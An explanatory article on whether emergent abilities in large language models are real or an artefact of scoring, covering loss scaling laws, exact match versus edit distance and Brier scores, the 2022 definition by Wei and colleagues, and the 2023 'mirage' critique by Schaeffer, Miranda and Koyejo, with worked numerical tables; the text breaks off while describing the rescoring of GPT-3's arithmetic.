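# Are Emergent Abilities a Mirage? How a Dispute over Metrics Changed the Concept of Emergence in Language Models

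## How language models are scaled and scored

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It writes essays, computer code or the answer to a sum by picking a next piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Since about 2020, developers have improved these programs largely by making them bigger, and most test scores have risen steadily as a result. On some tests, however, small models did no better than guessing, models several times their size did no better either, and then a still larger one did well. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent, and since 2022 they have argued over whether the jump occurs in the model's abilities or is produced by the scoring. Understanding the argument requires knowing what grows when a model gets bigger and how evaluators turn its output into a number.

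### What grows

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens, and its training collection of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Different token sequences can produce the same string. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that three different token sequences decode to "123" in GPT-4's tokenizer. This matters for scoring rules that count tokens.

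Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. During training, the model computes probabilities for the next token of a real text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The program repeats this over billions of tokens. The models in the 2020 scaling study had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, has 175 billion.

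Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers usually estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model computes its probabilities, and working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more operations. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, apply this estimate to several open model families. One of these families is Pythia, whose largest model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 2 × 10²² operations.

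Scale means the size of this training effort, measured in parameters, data or compute. These usually rise together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but took similar compute to train. A scaling curve plots performance against scale, and each point on it is usually one trained model. The horizontal axis is almost always logarithmic because scale varies so widely. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. The points can also be sparse. In early 2023, the GPT-3 models open to outside researchers came in four sizes, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next largest, with 6.7 billion.

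Training also involves chance. A random number generator sets the parameters' starting values and typically the order of the training data, and a single number, the seed, determines everything the generator produces. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different parameters and may score differently on a test. Patel and Han (2026) ran several seeds for this reason in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, after finding that benchmark scores add noise that they would have avoided by using loss, described below. Repeated runs are expensive at the largest scales, so most published data points come from one seed.

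After training, evaluators often test a model by few-shot prompting, placing a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question. An addition test might read "12 + 31 = 43", "24 + 15 = 39", "15 + 23 =". The examples show what kind of continuation the evaluator wants, without changing the model's parameters. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), typically used 10 to 100 examples. It called a test with one example one-shot and a test with only an instruction zero-shot. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) stress that developers do not explicitly include such tasks in pretraining, the initial stage of training, so success on them is a by-product of learning to predict text.

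### The loss and its power law

Per-token loss measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The per-token loss is the average over every token in a test text, which must be text the model did not train on. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information.

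What made the loss famous is how regularly it falls. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted one formula to models of images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and N₀ and α are constants that the researchers fit to the data. L∞ is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size. It is above zero because text and images are partly unpredictable. Only the second term shrinks as N grows.

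For mathematics problems, their fit was L∞ = 0.28, N₀ = 11,000 and α = 0.16. A model with 11 million parameters is a thousand times N₀, so the second term is 1,000 to the power −0.16, or 0.33, and the formula gives a loss of 0.61. At 110 million parameters it gives 0.51, and at 1.1 billion 0.44. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the second term by about 31%, so the loss falls by a smaller but predictable amount each time.

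Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the floor for language, even with data from the largest models of the time. The earlier fit by Kaplan and colleagues leaves out the floor and has a much smaller exponent, 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Going from 150 million parameters to 1.5 billion lowers the loss from about 2.74 to 2.30, which means the geometric average probability of the correct token rises from about 6% to 10%.

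This regularity led researchers to expect predictable performance. The trends held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with scale. A laboratory could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses, and predict the loss of a larger model before training it. There was also some evidence that the smoothness extended beyond the loss the models were first trained on. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to classify photographs, the classification loss also followed a power law, even at sizes where the original loss had nearly reached its floor. It was natural to suppose that performance on arithmetic or question answering would improve just as smoothly.

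The supposition rested on a track record, not a theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason for the power law is still unclear, and the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another. The law describes models that share a recipe and differ in scale, which is narrower than progress over time. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposed the measure as a shared yardstick for developers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that these losses fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable,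 because different tokenizers and data sets yield different numbers, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The loss still has some use as a guide to ability. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But a low loss on ordinary text is not the same as a correct answer to a particular question, and Hu and colleagues hold that the loss does not reliably predict performance on tasks. Evaluators therefore need other scores to measure task performance.

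### Five scoring rules

For the sum 15 + 23, the target output is "38". Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. Token edit distance counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target, so 0 is a perfect score. If each digit is one token, three possible answers score as follows.

| Output | Exact match | Token edit distance |
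|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 0 |
| 88 | 0 | 1 |
| 41 | 0 | 2 |

Unlike exact match, edit distance gives the two wrong answers different scores. But it does not measure how close the numbers are, since 88 is off by 50 and scores better than 41, which is off by 3. It also depends on the tokenizer. If "38", "88" and "41" were each a single token, both wrong answers would have an edit distance of 1.

The log-probability of the target can be measured without generating any output. The evaluator feeds in the question and the correct answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "3" and then 0.4 to "8". The probability of the whole answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its natural logarithm is −1.43. Dividing by the two tokens and reversing the sign gives the per-token loss on the answer, 0.71. If the evaluator draws each token at random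 according to the model's probabilities, the model gets the sum right about a quarter of the time. Many evaluators instead take the most probable token at each step. If some other digit has probability 0.45 after the "3", that procedure produces a wrong answer every time, and exact match is 0. The log-probability is also limited, because it covers only one spelling of one answer and leaves out other correct outputs the model might produce.

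Multiple-choice questions are scored differently. Consider "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the evaluator first obtains the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, say 0.08, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. These add up to 0.20 because the model spreads the rest over continuations that are not on the list. Dividing each by 0.20 gives 0.40 for Sydney, 0.35 for Canberra, 0.15 for Melbourne and 0.10 for Perth.

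Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Here Sydney has the highest probability, so the grade is 0. The Brier score takes the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for Canberra, 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them, which gives 0.65² + 0.40² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.615. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. Swapping the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra would change the grade from 0 to 1 and the Brier score from 0.615 to 0.515. Some researchers count only the term for the correct option, which would be 0.42 before the swap, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable. Graphs often show the Brier score and the edit distance with a minus sign, so that a rising line always means improvement.

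### Guessing and resolution

A score is hard to interpret without the random baseline, which is the average score that guessing would earn. This is 25% on four-option questions, 50% on yes-or-no questions, and practically zero on tasks with long free-form answers. A model that gives each of four options equal probability has a Brier score of 0.75. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a guesser will often score between about 20% and 30% by luck, so a model that scores 29% may only be guessing.

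Resolution is the smallest success rate that a test can distinguish from zero. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo set it at one divided by the number of test items. Suppose a small model's true success rate on some kind of problem is 0.2%, or one in 500. On a test of 100 items, it has about an 82% chance (0.998 to the power 100) of failing every one and scoring exactly zero. The evaluator would need about 1,500 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A score of zero on 100 items is compatible with any true success rate up to roughly 3%.

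An evaluator can improve the resolution by writing more items or sampling many answers to each one. Hu and colleagues sampled up to 100,000 answers per item and could measure success rates of around one in 100,000. Their method works only where guessing scores no points, because on four-option multiple-choice questions the 25% accuracy from guessing hides the small improvements they were looking for.

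In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They collected dozens of cases in which models score near the random baseline up to some scale and well above it afterwards. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps come mainly from scoring rules like exact match and multiple-choice grade, and secondarily from tests with too little resolution, while the models' underlying predictions improve smoothly. The dispute is over whether a sudden rise in a score is evidence of a sudden change in the model, and whether anyone could have forecast it from smaller models.

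## The 2022 definition and the claims packed into it

Wei and colleagues add two claims to the one-sentence definition quoted above. They say that nobody could have predicted such an ability directly by extrapolating from small models, and they call the jump in its scaling curve a phase transition, a term physicists use for changes like the freezing of water. Their paper is mostly a survey of published results, and its definition draws on three earlier texts written for slightly different purposes.

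### Three sources

The oldest is the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything, including minds and bodies, but denied that a scientist who knows those laws can work upward from them and reconstruct the rest. "Psychology is not applied biology," he wrote, "nor is biology applied chemistry." His main example was broken symmetry. The laws that govern atoms are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal settle into particular positions, and physicists need new concepts such as rigidity to describe the result. His argument doesn't require the change to be sudden or surprising. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

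Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, applied Anderson's slogan to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He uses "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale, and reserves "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. Uranium is a sharp case, because only a large enough lump sustains a chain reaction. Specialization is more continuous, since people in a growing population take up separate trades gradually. Later in the post, though, Steinhardt calls all four of his machine learning examples phase transitions, including the slow fall in the price of storage that made learning from large data sets practical. Wei and colleagues adopted his definition of emergence but made sharpness part of it again through the scaling curve.

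The third source is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. It describes a paradox in which a model's overall loss falls predictably with scale while its performance on a specific task can rise abruptly. They explain that a single task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so it can change quickly while the whole changes slowly, much as daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages. They also describe a different kind of surprise, which arises because users can type anything into a language model, so a capability may go unnoticed until somebody tries the right input. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

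### The evidence as it stood in 2022

Arithmetic was the best-known example. Ganguli and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues say three-digit addition and subtraction emerged with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. An ability could therefore count as present at a score of around 8%, because guessing scores almost nothing on these problems. The ability to add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers emerged only at 175 billion parameters.

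The scale at which an ability appeared also differed between model families. BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, includes a test that mixes three-digit sums with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 rose above zero on this test at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google family of models built for dialogue, did so only at 68 billion parameters, trained with about 10²³ operations.

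MMLU is a set of 57 tests on subjects such as history, law and mathematics. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer averaged no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Gopher's largest model reached 60%. The gains were largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics.

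Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance on it at every size when the prompt contained one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design and scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, though not with 62 billion parameters. Even the people who trained GPT-3 could not tell from its flat results that a larger one-directional model would succeed.

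Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it has no effect or hurts performance until the model is large enough. The main example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt show intermediate steps and the model writes out its own before answering. It beat ordinary prompting on math word problems only at about 10²³ training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, lowered performance in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 100 billion. But training a model to write out intermediate results helped with eight-digit addition from about 40 million parameters. The critical scales in the survey run from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with any single size at which models become capable.

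Two of the survey's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Another 58 improved smoothly with scale, 45 were flat, with no model doing better than guessing, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these categories. The authors concede that "near-random" is a matter of judgement, so two people had to agree on every emergent label. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the earliest examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

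### Five claims, and how they come apart

The definition and the discussion around it make five claims about an emergent ability:

- Absence: small models do not have it.
- Sharpness: it arrives over a small range of scale.
- Unpredictability: results from smaller models did not forecast it.
- Qualitative change: it differs in kind from what small models do.
- No explicit training: nobody trained the model to do it.

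Wei and colleagues treat some of these claims as consequences of others. They write that small models lack the ability and "thus" nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from them. That is nearly true by construction, because extrapolating a flat line at chance only gives more of the same line. Another method, such as one based on the loss, might still work. They also call prompted tasks unpredictable "in the sense that" pretraining does not explicitly include them, which concerns how developers trained the model, not whether anyone could forecast its performance.

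The sharpness claim is weaker than the plots suggest. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold gap, and the Gopher data in the survey jump from 7 billion to 280 billion, a 39-fold gap. The plotted points would be the same whether performance jumped or climbed steadily within the gap. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, make this their main objection to the sharpness claim and expect that models of intermediate size would show a smooth transition. For Gopher, it is well established that the abilities are absent at 7 billion parameters and present at 280 billion, but not how quickly they appear in between.

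A model can also gain an ability without being trained for it and improve at it smoothly with scale. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 set new records on two question-answering benchmarks, TriviaQA and PiQA, and PaLM did the same on three arithmetic reasoning benchmarks. Both beat systems trained specially for the tasks. Wei and colleagues say these abilities are not necessarily emergent, because the scaling curves were smooth and predictable. Conversely, some entries in their list did involve explicit training. Developers trained models to follow instructions and to write out intermediate results, and the benefit still appeared only above a certain size.

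Grokking, one of Steinhardt's examples, is another case in which some of the claims hold and others don't. In 2021 researchers trained small networks on artificially generated logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps the networks answered every training problem correctly and almost no new ones. At around 100,000 steps their score on new problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million it was nearly perfect. The change was sharp and arguably qualitative, but it happened while a single network was being trained on the same task it was tested on, with no increase in the number of parameters.

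A sharp change can be predictable. Physicists can calculate the mass of uranium at which a chain reaction sustains itself, for example. A steep rise may also not be a change in kind. One of Ganguli and colleagues' three examples of abrupt scaling is a set of Google models that write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem went from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. That is fast progress after very little over the previous two orders of magnitude in size, but it is hard to call a model that fails 87% of the time different in kind from one that fails 94% of the time.

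When Schaeffer and colleagues challenged emergent abilities in 2023, they reduced the concept to two of these claims, sharpness and unpredictability, so their results have little bearing on the other three.

### Cases that strain the definition

The requirement that an ability be absent from smaller models excludes almost nothing on its own, because a model with one or two parameters performs at random on practically every task. Wei accepts this point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) and credits the linguist Tal Linzen with suggesting that the definition state the size above which it applies. He adds that few people are pressing the objection, but it matters because evaluators have to decide where "small" begins before they can label any ability emergent. BIG-Bench also has a plain arithmetic task, on which models rose above chance at about 1 billion parameters. The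 survey leaves it out of the emergent group, which covers tasks that first emerged in the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models or in PaLM.

Another difficulty is that on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a smaller model had abilities that larger ones lacked, which is the reverse of what the definition describes. LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion did better. This PaLM model also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3, about 2.9 × 10²³ operations against 3.1 × 10²³. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, logic grid puzzles, reading comprehension questions from the GRE and questions in Persian.

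Wei and colleagues themselves report the 14 tasks, and suggest that PaLM had better data, with more code and more languages, and a design that splits numbers into single digits. They could not test these explanations because retraining a large model to isolate each difference would have cost too much. They respond that scale is not the only factor. A reader can keep the definition by applying it only within one family of models that share a recipe, where a larger PaLM can be compared with a smaller one. But then "emergent at 62 billion parameters" describes PaLM and the test together, and an ability that is emergent in one family may be missing from another.

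Critical scales also move as methods improve, and Wei and colleagues deny that the scale of emergence is "an immutable property of the ability". Instruction tuning at first helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group later got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers human raters preferred to those of much larger models. Prompts can also change the result. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that researchers can find simple techniques that greatly improve a model's results long after its training has ended. When a model fails a test of an ability, the failure therefore shows only that the prompts tried so far have not brought the ability out.

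### Abilities nobody trained for

Many researchers care less about the shape of the curve than about the fifth claim, that abilities such as translation are by-products of learning to predict text. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a blog post that accompanied the survey, notes that models also acquire chain-of-thought reasoning without explicit training for it.

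Rogers and Luccioni find two readings of this claim. On the weaker one, an ability is emergent if the developers did not know that the training data would teach it. This is easy to satisfy. For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, and the web is full of chess transcripts. On the stronger reading, the model must have had no training data for the ability at all. To establish that, someone would have to search the training text for any possible basis for the outputs. Makers of commercial models do not disclose their data, and even for open models researchers have no accepted method of deciding which passages count. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that there is no evidence for emergent properties in the strong sense. They make a good case that the claim is unproven, but without such a method nobody can show that it is false either.

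In 2023 Lu and colleagues tested the claim by asking how much of the reported performance depends on the examples in the prompt. Learning a task from such examples is called in-context learning. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's group evaluated models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all tasks except Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning accounts for the abilities that others had called emergent, and that instruction tuning improves general performance without producing real reasoning.

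Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu's result still holds, citing the high scores of later models such as OpenAI's o3 on mathematics and science questions. Those scores show that a language model can succeed without examples. They are weaker evidence about abilities that models were not trained for, because developers trained o3 to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Lu's result still stands for the models of 2023.

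If in-context learning accounts for dozens of reported abilities, the list of abilities nobody trained for becomes much shorter, but in-context learning itself is still on it and still unexplained. In 2021, Stanford researchers described GPT-3's few-shot performance as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The question is then why text prediction produces a general ability to pick up tasks from examples, rather than why large models can unscramble words.

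Changing the metric cannot test this claim, because a metric only scores a model's outputs after training has ended. Replacing exact match with edit distance may turn a sudden jump in scores into a gradual rise, but it doesn't change whether the training data contained the task or whether the developers aimed at it. Evidence about this claim has to come from searching the training data, removing parts of it, or changing the prompt as Lu and colleagues did.

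### BIG-Bench's numbers for a jump

The researchers behind BIG-Bench wanted a way to find sudden improvements without judging each curve by eye. For a series of models in order of size, let a step be the change in score from one model to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates their two formulas, which in words are:

I = ± (highest score − lowest score)

Linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

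Breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

I is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest, and negative otherwise. The formulas differ only in that linearity uses the mean of the squared steps and breakthroughness uses the median. One huge step raises the mean a great deal but may leave the median unchanged, so a curve with a single leap has low linearity and high breakthroughness. If every step is equal, both measures equal the number of steps, which is the highest linearity possible. The first series below is a steady climb, the second is an example that Berti and colleagues use, and the other two are variations on the second.

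| Scores in %, smallest model first | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 34, 62, 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 5, 75, 85, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 4, 5, 4, 5, 10, 20, 90 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

The third series jumps at the start and then levels off, and it receives the same scores as the second because the formulas ignore the order of the steps. The fourth adds three small models that perform about as well as the smallest one already there, and breakthroughness nearly triples even though the larger models' results are unchanged. This illustrates Linzen's point, since anyone can raise the measure by testing more models that are too small to do the task. If more than half of the steps are exactly zero, which is common when small models fail every item under exact match, the formula divides by zero.

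The formulas also use model size only to put the models in order, so the 13-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest models counts as one step, just as a doubling would. High breakthroughness is a reason to look at a curve, not a measurement of how sharp the change is. It also differs in places from the hand-sorted list. According to Berti and colleagues, BIG-Bench's researchers found high breakthroughness on modified arithmetic, detecting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements, but Wei and colleagues put the elements task among those where performance rises smoothly.

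### Flat accuracy, falling loss

In 2022, BIG-Bench's researchers had also noticed that the jumps depended on how they scored the task. The log-probability of the correct answers improved smoothly with scale, and Berti and colleagues report that the jumps disappeared under smoother metrics that give partial credit.

Wei and colleagues tested whether small models were improving while their accuracy was still at chance, using six BIG-Bench tasks that were emergent for LaMDA. They reasoned in advance that the loss on the correct answers would stay flat if the models were not improving and fall if they were. It fell on all six tasks. On the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss went down for models up to 27 billion parameters even though the error rate stayed near 100%. The loss curve was not perfectly smooth, since it bent at the scale where the error rate dropped.

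The three multiple-choice tasks show that a falling loss does not necessarily mean a model has become better at identifying correct answers. On these tasks, the loss fell on both the correct and the incorrect options. Wei and colleagues explain that this can happen, even though the probabilities must add up to one, because larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers two yes-or-no questions and gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. Its average loss is 2.31 on the correct options and also 2.31 on the incorrect ones. A larger model that gives every option a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on both. The loss is more than two thirds lower because the larger model avoids the confident wrong answer, but it is no better at identifying the correct options.

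Part of the smooth improvement on such tasks may therefore be better hedging rather than progress toward the right answer. Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the probabilities of correct and incorrect options began to separate. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found a similar separation on six BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness. In models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between correct and incorrect options started to widen at about the point in training when performance began to rise sharply.

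Wei and colleagues concluded that the six tasks were still emergent and that metrics without partial credit are "at best an incomplete explanation". They argued that exact match on a long problem may hide gradual gains in the intermediate steps, but that this does not explain why the quality of those steps rises above chance. Three tasks with written answers jumped under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including those that give credit for partly matching text. The researchers could not use the falling loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Emergence also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option.

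The last reason is weak, because multiple-choice grade gives no partial credit either.

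## The argument that the metric makes the jump

Rylan Schaeffer, a graduate student at Stanford, began to doubt emergent abilities during a lecture about them, when he noticed that many seemed to appear only under very specific ways of scoring, as he recounts in Stanford HAI's news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). With Miranda and Koyejo, he argued that scores can jump even when models improve smoothly, because metrics such as exact match and multiple-choice grade give no credit for a near miss.

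The argument starts from the fact that per-token loss falls smoothly with scale. Exact match is a nonlinear measure of this improvement because every token of an answer has to be right. Multiple-choice grade is a discontinuous one because only the top-ranked option counts. Under either metric, the score can stay near its floor while the loss falls a long way, and then climb fast. Small tests make this worse, because several models in a row whose success rates are too low for the test to detect look like a flat line. Schaeffer and colleagues add that having too few large models hides the shape of the climb. A curve can therefore look like an emergent ability even when the models improve gradually.

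### From loss to score

The probability p that the model gives to the correct token is exp(−loss). For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss follow a power law in the number of parameters N, (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. They say that the argument does not depend on this particular form. Unlike the formula that Henighan and colleagues fitted, this power law has no floor, so the loss approaches zero as N grows. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where the question fully determines the answer and a good enough model could give the correct digits a probability close to 1.

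Now take an answer of L tokens, and suppose that each token is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all L to be right, which has probability p multiplied by itself L times. Edit distance counts errors, and each of the L positions contains an error with probability 1 − p. This gives:

Exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

Token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p) = L(1 − exp(−loss))

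These formulas come from the paper's main text. Its appendix gives the edit distance as L(1 − ε), where ε is the error probability, so a perfect model would get the worst possible score.

Here is what the formulas give for a five-token answer and six models, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Model | Per-token loss | p | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.000006 | 4.5 |
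| 2 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 6 (largest) | 0.075 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.4 |

Edit distance improves by 0.3 to 1.2 tokens at every step, while exact match stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 problems, model 1 will almost certainly score zero, model 2 has a 78% chance of doing so, and the other four will get about 5, 22, 47 and 69 right. An evaluator would need about 1,200 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing model 2 succeed at least once, and nearly half a million for model 1.

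Suppose also that nobody had trained models 4 and 5. The typical scores would then be 0, 0, 5 and 69, which looks very much like the published curves. The models that the Stanford group could test had roughly this spacing, with three small ones fairly close together and one far larger.

The largest proportional gain comes where the curve looks flat. Model 2 is about 400 times as likely as model 1 to get a problem right, whereas model 6 is only about 1.5 times as likely as model 5. If the evaluator plotted exact match on a logarithmic vertical axis, with enough data to measure it, the curve would rise quickly at first and then flatten, so the location of the "jump" depends on the axis as well as the metric.

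Model 1 is no better at addition than a program that writes five random digits, which would get each digit right a tenth of the time and have an edit distance of about 4.5. An even smaller model that had not learned to answer with digits would have a worse edit distance. Its improvement to the level of model 1 would show on the smooth curve, although it would be no better at adding.

### Steep but continuous

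By the formula, expected exact match is a continuous function of the loss, so there is no model size at which the score leaps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that gradual change remains gradual under a continuous metric. A "jump" in exact match can therefore only be a steep part of a continuous curve, and how steep it must be to count as a jump is a matter of judgment.

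Miranda said in a 2024 interview that the exponential alone should produce sharp jumps, even for one-token answers, and that longer answers make matters worse. The table suggests, more exactly, that under a power law a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Answer length and loss enter the formula only as a product, so doubling the length has the same effect as doubling the loss. A ten-token answer would therefore get the exact-match scores in the table one model later: 0.000006 from model 2, 0.0025 from model 3, and so on.

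A one-token answer would score 9%, 30%, 55%, 74%, 86% and 93% on the same six models, with no flat stretch. Longer answers push small models' scores close to zero, which produces the flat stretch that is half of what people see as emergence. *Finite Certificates* derives how much the rise in scores is delayed for items that require k separate fields to be correct. If the error on each field shrinks with scale to the power −α, the paper's bound on the scale needed to reach a given exact-match score is k^(1/α) times as large as for a single field. If each model in the table is ten times the size of the one before, a five-token answer needs a model about 210 times as large as a one-token answer does to reach the same score. The paper also reports that in trained models, scores jumped on items with several fields and rose gradually on items with one.

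Multiple-choice grade, by contrast, is discontinuous on any single question. The grade changes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the correct option passes that of the most probable wrong option, and *Finite Certificates* proves that such a jump can occur however small the steps in the underlying quantity are. But evaluators report an average over many questions, which *From Approximation to Emergence* writes as the probability that a continuous hidden score exceeds a cutoff.

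Suppose the average hidden score rises evenly over five models, from two points below the cutoff to two points above it. If the questions vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, the shares above the cutoff are 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%, which is a gradual S-curve. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, the shares are 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%, even though the average rises in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues describe multiple-choice grade as "akin to a step function", which is right for one question, but a whole benchmark's score jumps only if most of its questions cross the cutoff at about the same scale.

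### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored and retested

The Stanford group first tested the GPT-3 family, including the versions that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, because outsiders could query it and because its arithmetic was the leading example in the 2022 papers. The models available in March 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that switching to edit distance would turn the jump into a smooth improvement, and that adding test problems would show that small models have a low but nonzero success rate. They also predicted that lengthening the target would lower exact match geometrically, by the same factor for each extra token, while raising edit distance roughly in proportion.

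On both tasks, exact-match scores jumped when the target had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with scale. The comparison is clean because only the scoring differs. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo described the idea as asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

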